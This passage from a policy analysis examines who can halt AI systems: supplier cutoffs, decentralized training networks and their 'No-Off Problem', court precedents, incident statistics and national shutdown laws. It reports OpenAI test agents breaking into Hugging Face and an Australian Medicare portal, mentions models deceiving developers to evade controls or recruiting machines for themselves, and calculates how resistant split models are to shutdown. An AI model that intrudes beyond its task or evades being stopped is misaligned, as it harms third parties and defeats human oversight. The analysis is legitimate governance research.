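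### What happened to Nayara and the prosecutor

No government seems to have ordered an AI model off a sovereign cloud. The best evidence of how a supplier would respond to such an order comes from two disputes over office software in 2025.

On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. Four days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services. Nayara complained that it had paid for the licences in full and that Microsoft had locked it out of its own data, although neither American nor Indian law required this. It sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the judge had ruled on the merits.

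Microsoft apparently cut Nayara off because it has a large business in Europe and thought European sanctions might apply to it, although the EU had given no order to anyone in India. So the relevant government isn't always the supplier's own, and a German ministry might have to consider every state in which Microsoft has something to lose. It is mildly encouraging that the service returned just after a lawsuit in the customer's own country, which may have been enough to restore it. But while a refinery can get by for eight days with a substitute email provider, a hospital that has built its work around one AI model might find eight days much harder.

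The other case concerns Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. President Trump sanctioned him in February 2025 over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to provide him with services. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court.

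Both versions could be accurate. Microsoft said it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. Microsoft may have closed only the official's account, or the court may have closed it to protect everyone else's. Neither side has published enough detail to show which happened. If the court closed it, the case is more worrying for anyone relying on a sovereign cloud, because a European operator such as Delos might also cut off a user without being ordered to. That autumn, German newspapers reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

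### Microsoft's promises to Europe

Microsoft had already tried to address these worries. In April 2025 Smith promised that the company would fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and that it would write this promise into its contracts with European governments. Microsoft would also keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if it ever had to suspend those operations.

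This is worth taking seriously. Microsoft fought the Dublin warrant for more than four years, though handing over the emails would have been much cheaper. It also stands to lose a great deal of European business if customers conclude that the US government can turn off their software.

But Microsoft has promised only to contest an order, and it would probably have to comply while the case went on unless a judge suspended the order. In June 2026 Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with an order. Microsoft's promise covers orders to suspend cloud operations in Europe, and it isn't clear that it would help an individual customer under sanctions, as Khan and Nayara were. The code stored in Switzerland would be useful only to people who already knew how to run a cloud with it. Delos's engineers would be better placed than most, but they would be taking over software that thousands of Microsoft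 employees maintain.

None of this binds OpenAI. The Swiss vault, as Microsoft described it, holds Microsoft's code, and a working Delos Cloud would not help the clerk in the ministry if the model were no longer available. Germany could ask OpenAI for a similar arrangement, in which a German trustee would hold a copy of the weights and the keys, under a licence that continued after an American order. OpenAI would have good reason to refuse, since its weights are among its most valuable property, and the US Commerce Department might forbid the arrangement even if OpenAI agreed.

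A cheaper precaution is to keep another model ready on the same machines. Two of the eight-processor servers described earlier have enough memory for Kimi K3, and Delos is supposed to have 4,000 processors. German ministries would probably not want a Chinese model, but they could use a smaller one from the French developer Mistral, which has published the weights of several of its models. After an American order, officials would get worse answers from the replacement, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft could turn it off.

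## Models trained by networks in which no one holds all the weights

A judge can name Mistral, like the other developers in these cases, in an order. Some start-ups want to train models on computers that many separate people and firms connect over the internet, with no company in charge and nobody holding all the weights. An order to halt such a model would have no obvious recipient.

### How distant machines can train one model

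Processors in a data centre exchange far more data during training than a home internet connection can carry. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that ordinary methods would take about 5,000 years to train a model of R1's size over typical consumer connections.

Developers have two ways around this. One is to have each participant train a full copy of the model alone for a while, then exchange compressed summaries of the changes with the others and average them. Covenant AI used this method to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges and shrank each summary by a factor of more than 146.

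Developers can instead split the model into pieces. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each working on the previous one's output, so different machines can hold different layers. Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, this way in May and June 2026. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that the model had seven pieces, each on several machines. A coordinating program sends some text to a machine with the first piece, sends the result to a machine with the next, and continues until the last piece predicts the next words. It then sends the error back through the same machines, which use it to adjust their weights. Machines with the same piece regularly average a small part of their weights so that they don't drift apart.

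If a machine disappears, the program sends its work to another machine that holds the same piece of the model. During the 40-day run, contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

Everyone who trained Covenant-72B held their own copy, and Covenant AI also published the weights, so halting that model would be as hard as halting R1. The problem is different for a model whose weights are split so that no one holds all of them.

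### Keeping contributors from taking the whole model

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024), who works at Pluralis, proposes paying contributors with shares in the model, in proportion to the compute they supply. Users would pay for access, and the shareholders would profit. Long calls this Protocol Learning. The scheme fails if a contributor can take all the weights and set up a cheaper service. Giving each contributor one piece of the weights doesn't prevent this, because someone could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every piece.

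*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to stop this by making pieces of the model taken at different times incompatible. Suppose one piece multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The machines holding them agree on a random number, say 2. One doubles its 6 to 12 and the other halves its 5 to 2.5, so together they still multiply by 30. Later they repeat this with 4 and get 48 and 0.625, which also multiply to 30. A thief who took the first piece before this second change and the other piece after it would have 12 and 0.625, which multiply to 7.5 instead of 30.

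The real method uses large grids of random numbers, which the machines discard after use. In a test on a billion-parameter model, each grid was 2,048 by 2,048, and changing the pieces every 30 seconds made the model about 3% slower to answer. Repairing a model stitched together from mismatched pieces took at least 60% of the compute needed to train an equivalent model from scratch.

That would deter most thieves, but it falls short of Long's original standard, under which extracting the model should cost more than training a new one. A large company or a government could afford 60% of that cost. The researchers also simulated the network on single machines and assumed that most participants were honest. The method doesn't stop someone who holds every piece at the same moment, because those pieces fit together.

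### The No-Off Problem

Long's No-Off Problem is that no one can halt such a model alone. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a model spread over a network keeps running as long as enough machines remain to hold it. Contributors would lose income by leaving, and new ones would have a reason to join. Long also worries that a model able to influence people could recruit more machines for itself.

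He suggests that outsiders could ruin a dangerous training run by repeatedly joining and submitting false work. This would work only if the network checked contributions loosely, and it wouldn't undo the training of a finished model. If the checks were strict, he thinks the only option might be to physically disrupt the communications infrastructure.

A model split into pieces stops once all the machines holding any one piece are gone, because it needs every piece to run. Long is therefore too pessimistic in writing that all participants would have to withdraw their machines within a short time.

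Suppose a model has 40 pieces, each on 5 randomly placed machines, and nobody can replace a machine that stops. A state can shut down 60% of machines, so the chance that it reaches all five machines with a particular piece is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%. It has 40 pieces to try, and the chance that it gets every copy of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.6⁵)⁴⁰ ≈ 96%.

The table compares this with keeping five complete copies, which add up to the same quantity of weights, each at its own randomly placed site. In that case, the state has to reach all five sites to halt the model.

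| Share of machines or sites the state can reach | Chance of halting the model in 40 pieces | Chance of halting five full copies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 34% | 1% |
| 60% | 96% | 8% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 33% |

A model that needs every part is therefore still much easier to halt, even when five machines hold each part, but a state that reaches only a fifth of the machines will almost certainly fail whether or not every part is needed. The calculation assumes random placement. If the designers put one machine for each part in a country that refuses to cooperate, the model will still run, though perhaps very slowly, even if the state shuts down every other machine.

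A network that replaces lost machines is also much harder to halt. As long as one machine with a piece survives, a new machine can download the piece from it. If replacement takes an hour, a state that shuts down machines over several weeks, as courts grant the orders, may never have all five offline at once. It would need to find the machines in advance and shut them down at the same time, probably with other states' help.

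Saved copies remove much of the advantage that splitting a model gives a state trying to halt it. If someone keeps a complete backup at one random location, the state must reach that location too, and its chance of a permanent halt at 60% reach falls from 96% to 58%. With three such backups, it falls to 21%. The contributors would still need enough machines to run the backup, so a state could interrupt the model even if it couldn't halt it permanently.

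To retrain the model without the network's cooperation, a state must reach at least one machine holding each piece, and must reach them all at the same moment if the pieces keep changing. A state that can reach 60% of the machines has a 66% chance of doing this, and one that can reach 20% has practically none. A state that reaches every piece could also take a copy of the model for itself.

### Who could switch off the networks of 2026

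No large project yet has the No-Off Problem, because each depends on a central company. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) found in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that no training protocol was fully decentralised, although some developers were aiming for that. A year later, Avraham and colleagues wrote that the Pluralis-8B run "was not decentralized".

Pluralis kept the first and last pieces entirely on its own machines. It also ran four machines for each of the other five pieces, alongside about 60 contributors' machines at any one time. Only Pluralis's machines did the averaging. Pluralis also ran a gatekeeper program that decided who could join, assigned them a piece and gave them credentials that soon expired. If Pluralis had turned off its eight machines with the first piece, training would have stopped whatever the contributors wanted.

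Pluralis also had machines for all seven pieces and saved checkpoints, the records from which training can resume, about every eight hours. So it could apparently have assembled the whole model, although *Agora* says that no single party ever possesses the full weights. That seems true of the outside contributors, who could join only the five middle pieces.

| Model | Parameters | What each participant held | Who coordinated the training | Score on MMLU, an exam-style test |
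|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Full copy | Prime Intellect, with approved participants | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Full copy | Nous Research, with approved participants | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Full copy | Covenant AI, open to anyone with suitable hardware | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | One of seven pieces | Pluralis Research, open to suitable consumer hardware up to a limit | Not a target of the run |

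Covenant AI had less control over who took part, but parts of its system were still centralized. A program called a validator scored participants' updates and chose which ones to include. Participants exchanged updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American company that a US court can easily reach. Covenant AI also changed the training settings during the run when fewer participants turned up than expected. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a small-scale design in which each worker trains its own block of layers, but a coordinator or group of peers still combines the updates.

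These models are also far from the frontier. Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind when they reported it in March 2026. On the MMLU exam, it scored slightly higher than Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023 and which scored 65.6%. Consilience, tested at the end of its first run, scored close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned almost nothing that the exam measures. Pluralis wanted to show that its system worked, and reported that its model learned nearly as well as one trained the same way on a conventional cluster.

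Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (roughly a word) of training text. That meets the EU's rough test for a general-purpose model but is about a twentieth of the level at which the law presumes systemic risk. Pluralis-8B took 3.1 × 10²², which is below both thresholds. Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based training runs it knew of in December 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute used for xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B is in the same range as those runs.

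Epoch AI found that the compute used by projects that train models over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier training had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect them to catch up this decade, mainly because it doubts that they can gather enough processors.

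Long expects the opposite, that paid networks will outgrow any company. He points out that Bitcoin miners use about 17 gigawatts of electricity, while 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors use about 0.24. But electricity is the wrong thing to compare, because Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train language models, so a network would have to attract expensive processors. Epoch AI values all the Bitcoin equipment at around $30 billion, which would buy roughly one gigawatt-scale AI data centre. A network that attracted that much money could train a frontier model by 2025 standards, but it wouldn't have far more computing power than the largest companies.

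### Whether such networks would reduce risk

Long considers the No-Off Problem the most significant long-term risk of Protocol Learning, yet argues that these networks would make frontier AI safer overall. His best argument is that no contributor could remove a model's safeguards alone. Perplexity could alter R1 on its own because it had the published weights, but contributors who each hold one piece would need the network's agreement. If the protection against extraction works, that is an advantage over publishing the weights. It would also help with halting, because nobody would have a complete copy to fall back on. But contributors who profit from the model might approve a dangerous change, or refuse a safety fix that makes the model less useful.

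He also argues that publishing the training data and methods would remove the risk of hidden dangerous behaviour, but researchers can't predict everything a model will do from its training data, so they have to test it and, ideally, examine its weights. Long and colleagues concede that people can't inspect or disable the weights of an unextractable model, and that this could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model and enforce usage policies, but those participants would earn money from the usage they were policing. An open network may also admit strangers who want to plant a hidden flaw during training, although Pluralis and Covenant AI both screen for bad contributors.

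Long's argument about power depends on his forecast that a shared network will be able to train larger models than any company or state, which he thinks would give them less reason to race. If the networks stay much smaller, as Epoch AI expects, the race will continue and the networks will add to the risk. He is more persuasive when he argues that smaller countries could contribute compute and get a say in a model's design. Denmark had no say when Commerce cut off Fable 5. But shares would still depend on how much compute each participant contributed, and most compute is in the United States and China.

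A split network looks safer than published weights but less safe than one company's servers if the main goal is to be able to stop a dangerous model. Long makes a reasonable case that such a network would have other benefits, but these don't make the model easier to switch off.

### Whom a court could name

A court that wanted to halt a run like Pluralis-8B could name Pluralis in an order, or try the cloud companies that host the stable machines. Two American cases about cryptocurrency, neither of which involved AI, suggest what a court could do if the developers had left, the gatekeeper and backups were gone, and a few hundred contributors in 30 countries were running the model by themselves.

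*CFTC v Ooki DAO* concerned a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a group that runs software by letting holders of digital tokens vote. The company bZeroX had run an unregistered platform for leveraged trading in cryptocurrency. In 2021 it handed control to the DAO, and its founders told members that this would protect the platform from regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, settled with the founders and sued the DAO in federal court in San Francisco in September 2022. The DAO had no office, so the CFTC delivered the court papers through the DAO's help chat and posted a notice in its online forum.

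In December 2022, Judge William Orrick held that the CFTC could sue Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, rejecting cryptocurrency groups' argument that a DAO is a technology and cannot be sued. In California, an unincorporated association is roughly a group of people with a common purpose who act under a common name, where fairness requires treating them as one legal entity. Orrick also accepted how the CFTC had delivered the papers, after it had also served the founders as token holders. Nobody appeared for the DAO, and in June 2023 he entered a default judgment that imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading, and ordered the DAO and any company hosting its website to take the site down.

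The Ooki DAO ruling would apply fairly well to Protocol Learning as Long describes it, since contributors would own shares, take part in governance and act under a common name. It would apply less well to a person who only lends a processor for a week. Other courts needn't follow the ruling, because a single trial judge made it with no defendant arguing against it. Naming the group as a defendant also wouldn't stop its machines. The order against Ooki DAO targeted a website, which a hosting company could take down, but a court would still have to find the people or firms running the 200 machines in the example.

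In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Part of the service consisted of programs on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain, and the developers had given up all power to change or remove those programs. Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans held in *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The statute let it block property in which foreigners had an interest, and the judges reasoned that nobody can own a program that nobody can control or keep others from using. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March.

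The comparison with *Van Loon* seems weak, although a network's lawyers would cite the case if the Treasury sanctioned their model. Each machine in the network has an owner who can turn it off. The weights are also easier to treat as property than the Tornado Cash programs were, because Long and colleagues designed their method to let the network exclude people who hadn't paid. The ruling interpreted one sanctions statute and covered only the unchangeable programs, so it wouldn't stop a court from ordering a contributor to disconnect under some other law. The ruling would help a network more if the designers found a way to run the model so that nobody could exclude users or change it, but contributors would then have less reason to pay for the machines.

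If the sanctions were valid, Americans would have to stop contributing to the network, but people elsewhere could legally continue unless their own governments acted. If Americans ran 60% of the machines in the 40-piece example and all disconnected on the same day, before anyone could replace them, the model would almost certainly stop for users everywhere. If they left one by one over a month, contributors in other countries would have time to copy each piece to new machines.

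## What the record of AI incidents shows about who stops a system

Orders like Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 or the Dutch injunction against Grok are unusual. In most recorded cases where an AI system causes harm, nobody interrupts it. The main evidence comes from Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit group. The database collects reports of actual or narrowly avoided harm that would not have occurred without an AI system.

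Perez used 80 of the 1,480 incidents in the database as of May 2026 to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently answered the questions for the other 1,400. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had fixed in advance, and decided the disputed cases about agents and physical harm himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%.

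In this study, Perez counts an action as a stop only if it interrupts the harm. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. So the 80% includes many cases in which somebody later apologised, fixed the system or went to court.

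### Who made the 241 stops

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or host | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Companies, government agencies and courts have all stopped AI systems. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in 2016 because it was producing racist messages. A California agency suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

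Companies made 110 of the stops, and agencies and courts made 99, which is about 8% of all the incidents. Public authorities may have more influence than this suggests, since a company often acts because it expects an order. X announced its filters on Grok two days after Ofcom opened an investigation, and a count like this would credit the change to the company.

Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or administrative law, and 13 on private claims. In one of the private cases, an Italian court ruled that Deliveroo's system for ranking its riders was discriminatory. Courts are more willing to enforce foreign judgments in private cases, but those cases stopped fewer systems than public-law cases did.

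### What was missing in the other cases

Perez asked whether anyone could have stopped the system in the incidents where it wasn't stopped. He found that stopping it was possible, at least in principle, in every case. In 340 cases, somebody had the means and the authority but didn't act. Among the other 632, legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, illustrates the first kind of gap. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it, and the courts that heard challenges let its use continue. A 2016 crash in which a Tesla drove under a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver, illustrates the second. The car's cameras didn't distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky, and no technology then available would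 have stopped the car in time.

The balance reverses for physical harm, where authority was missing in 13 cases and technology in 51, and for agents, where the counts were 5 and 30. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agents, and they make up 23 of the 30 technical gaps. Only six involved software agents, too few to show whether new laws would help stop frontier models acting as agents, like those OpenAI was testing in July 2026.

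Somebody stopped 32% of the agents in the study, compared with 18% of the systems that only produce an output for a person to use. Perez can't say whether the difference is because agents are more dangerous or because institutions are warier of them.

### How reliable the counts are

The two models gave the same answer about what stopped a system in about 80% of incidents, and about whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but the figures for missing authority and missing technology still depend on the feasibility judgment, the less reliable of the two. Perez has no agreement figure for the choice between those two categories. When he rechecked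 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five.

A coding rule also affects the result. Perez classified harm from AI-generated content that spreads on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap because he judged that the victims mainly lacked a legal duty to rely on and a remedy that works across borders. He also noted that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, and he accepted that a reader who gives this more weight would call many of the gaps technical.

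If 190 of the 506 legal gaps were reclassified as technical, there would be 316 of each. Informational harms account for 236 of the legal gaps. That category includes many deepfakes, but also harms such as biased classification, so not all 236 depend on the rule. Still, the claim that authority is missing four times as often as technology is much less secure than the claim that most systems kept running. Deciding the disputed cases about stops the other way would raise the share without a stop from 80% to about 86%.

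That higher share would still cover only reported incidents. If an engineer notices a fault and shuts a system down before it hurts anyone, the case probably never reaches the database. The real share of dangerous systems that somebody stops is therefore likely higher than 20%, though nobody knows by how much.

### What the study can't show about borders

Perez didn't code where the developer, the host and the victims were located, so his figures can't show whether a foreign developer is harder to stop than a domestic one, or whether dividing a model among several countries makes a stop less likely. The 506 legal gaps aren't evidence of either. COMPAS was an American program used in American courts, so no border prevented anyone from suspending it. Perez based his rule for coding deepfakes partly on the lack of a cross-border remedy, so that lack can't also be a finding of his study.

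A single stop in the data can also include separate decisions by several countries. Perez records the 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, after two crashes, as an agency order by the US Federal Aviation Administration. China had grounded the aircraft two days earlier, and the EU's regulator one day earlier. Each authority controlled only its own airspace and airlines, much as the Commission could withdraw a model only from the EU market.

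A researcher could add the missing information by recording where each harm occurred and where the system's developer and host were, then comparing how often domestic and foreign systems were stopped. The host would be the hardest to identify, because news reports about a harmful chatbot rarely mention whose servers it ran on.

### Hugging Face and the unknown intruder

The data end in May 2026, just before two incidents in which the victims didn't know whose system had harmed them. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. The platform noticed the attack and ended it, but didn't know who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later, according to Perez.

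Hugging Face didn't need permission to defend its own machines, but it could protect only those, and the agents were running on computers it didn't control. The three conditions for an effective order depend on somebody knowing whom to address, and Hugging Face didn't know that during those four days.

Courts sometimes make orders against people they can't name. In 2011 an English judge barred unidentified people from distributing intimate images from a woman's missing phone. American claimants sue "John Doe" in such cases. These orders work best when they also bind a known company that the unknown person depends on. In 2010 Microsoft sued 27 John Does over Waledac, a network of hijacked computers, and obtained an order that made the registry for .com addresses disable 277 of them. In a similar case in 2011, a judge let the US government take over the servers that controlled the Coreflood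 network and send infected computers in the United States a command to stop running the Coreflood program.

Hugging Face could have asked a federal judge for something similar, such as an order requiring a cloud or network company to say which customer the traffic came from. The order would have been fairly easy to enforce against an American company, but a host in another country might have insisted on one from its own courts. The main obstacle would have been time, because an intrusion by software can be over before a judge has read the application. Perez points out that even with a very fast court, it takes time to detect a threat, work out where to intervene and apply for an order.

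Both companies are American, so once OpenAI had identified itself, a US court would have had the authority and reach to order it to suspend the test and keep its records. But Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by then.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian government learned much later that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its systems. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records.

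Documents the government released in November show delays in reporting the breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the email a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September.

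The agent had finished its work in June, so by Perez's definition nobody stopped it. Australia could have closed its own portal that morning but had no reason to. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, the agency could have closed the portal about a month earlier. That would have kept anyone else from using the same weakness, but the intrusion was already over.

### What Australia could have ordered from OpenAI

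Australia is in the weakest version of the position of country C, the invented country in the opening example, because the harm happened there but no Australian company was offering or hosting the model that caused it. Australia still had some influence over OpenAI, which has a team there and customers it wants to keep. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, contacted that team on 16 September. If an Australian court had ordered OpenAI to keep its agents out of government computers, OpenAI would probably have obeyed.

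An order to stop testing the model altogether would have been more doubtful. Australia had no binding AI statute that could have supported one, and if the tests ran in the United States, OpenAI could have argued that they were outside an Australian court's jurisdiction. An American court would not have had to enforce the order. Australia could also have asked the US government to act, but could not have forced it to.

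Criminal law punishes conduct rather than halting a system, and it fits this case poorly. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to access restricted data without permission, and it can apply to conduct abroad that has results in Australia. But the offender has to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article also says that the agent broke no current law, which goes further than the police did, since the lack of an investigation doesn't show that no offence took place.

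HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* reports that the Australian government also wants leading developers to train and run frontier models in local data centres. This would give it the power to shut off the machines on its own soil, as the UAE can with Stargate. A developer could still run its riskiest tests elsewhere, and the threat of criminal penalties might discourage it from building in Australia at all.

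### What the Australian inquiries have found

A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI on 6 October. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised and agreed that Services Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to report such incidents and said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The committee does not appear to have published its conclusions.

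The government also commissioned a rapid review from its own agencies. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the report, apparently for national security reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of the recommendations. One is that the government consider mandatory reporting within a set time. Another suggests protecting developers who promptly report incidents and near misses. A third raises the possibility of a new offence for a company whose model does harm if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Such an offence would avoid the difficulty about intention.

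The recommendations don't create any duties by themselves. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and to set up a regulator that can impose large penalties. Bot Mutiny lists six obligations that the government is considering for AI companies, including security controls, rapid notification and independent testing of models. None of the six would require a company to halt a model on the regulator's order, although the bill may add that duty.

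A reporting duty would have helped in June only if OpenAI had known what its agent was doing. The company has since begun monitoring models in real time during training, and Kwon said this let it warn the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Australian agency also took more than five days after receiving the email to close the portal, so a legal reporting deadline for developers would need to come with a monitored address for reports.

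### When nobody can search the logs

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach during a review of its agents' past activity that it began after the Hugging Face incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Like Australia, many of them may have had no idea that anything had happened.

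This way of identifying an operator depends on a developer that runs the model itself, keeps records and is willing to admit what it finds. If somebody had run the agent on a private copy of Kimi K3, Moonshot would have had no record of it, and only the person responsible would have had the agent's logs. Services Australia would have had to find the intrusion in its own records and trace it back through the network companies that carried it, perhaps in several countries. Requiring developers to report incidents would not have helped, because Moonshot would have known no more than Services Australia did.

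## Laws and proposals that name the stopping authority in advance

Most AI laws that deal with dangerous systems require someone to report them but don't specify who may switch them off. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require frontier developers to notify a state office of critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade controls. As Perez points out, neither law authorizes that office, or anyone else, to interrupt the model.

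Perez searched forty AI governance instruments for authority to halt an AI system and found it in seven. He counted a binding provision if it lets a public body order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires a system to be built so that somebody can halt it. He excluded measures against a single user, which leave the system running for everybody else.

| Instrument | Who can stop the system or order a stop | Trigger | What stops |
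|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers, deployers and national authorities; the Commission for models | A breach or a risk | A high-risk system, or a system's or model's availability in the EU |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Any central government agency, through the company | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister | A breach found by an investigation | The breach, which may mean the service |
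| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | The system |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Providers and regulators | Illegal content, or refusal to correct a breach | Generation of the content, or the service |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | Providers and regulators | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a breach | The service |
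| California's AI Transparency Act | The developer, within 96 hours | A licensee disables the labelling of AI content | That licensee's use |

Only Article 93 of the EU's AI Act applies to a general-purpose model rather than a product or service. None of the seven covers the servers a model runs on, the chips or the power supply, and none is addressed to repositories such as Hugging Face. Perez says his list is probably incomplete, so other countries may have binding stops that he missed.

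China's 2023 measures require the national internet regulator to notify other bodies, which then take "technical and other necessary measures" against services from outside the mainland. In practice this probably means blocking the service in China.

Naming a role in advance can also put the duty to stop a system on the wrong company. Under the EU Act, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider. The original provider loses that status for the system, even if it still runs it. It must give the new provider technical access, but Perez notes that under the Act this access is for proving compliance, not for stopping the system. The firm with the legal duty to disable the system may therefore have to ask another firm to do it.

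### Korea's emergency shutdown

Korea adopted its emergency-shutdown provision in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. The head of any central government agency may request a shutdown when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to a company that develops or uses the technology or provides the service, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to.

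That choice of recipients suits a divided model. If a Korean company offered a medical assistant built on an American model, and the assistant began recommending lethal doses, the health ministry could go directly to the Korean company without first proving a breach of any AI rule.

But nobody has to build a shutdown mechanism. The science minister can only recommend one, and a company without one could plausibly give that as its good cause. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no institution behind it. He doesn't mention that spreading it also lets the agency that first sees the danger act without having to find the right office. But two agencies could send the same company contradictory requests.

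Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since 22 January 2026, adds no power to stop a running system in an emergency. The science minister can order a company to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The Act's only mention of emergency shutdown is in a provision to fund research into how it might work.

The newer Act does make foreign companies easier to reach. A foreign AI company with no address in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it is large enough, for example if it has a million daily users there. The representative submits safety documents and helps with the rules on high-impact systems, and if it breaks the Act, the law treats the company as having done so. Like its EU counterpart, the representative has no control over the model. It isn't clear that an agency could deliver a shutdown request to the representative, because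 such requests are made under the older Act and the representative's duties come from the newer one. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative, or for defying the minister's order, is 30 million won (about $20,000). That is too little to influence a large developer, which would obey to keep its Korean customers.

### How Vietnam divides the work

Vietnam's National Assembly adopted an AI law in December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026, according to the government's translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026). Perez thinks the law assigns stopping duties more completely than any other national instrument in his survey.

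Under Vietnam's AI law, the developer and the provider must promptly repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. The provider has this duty even if another company developed the system, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* explains. Individual users and organisations that use the system in their work must record and report the incident and help to resolve it. State agencies verify what happened and, when necessary, can require a suspension, recall or reassessment without waiting for the companies to fail to act.

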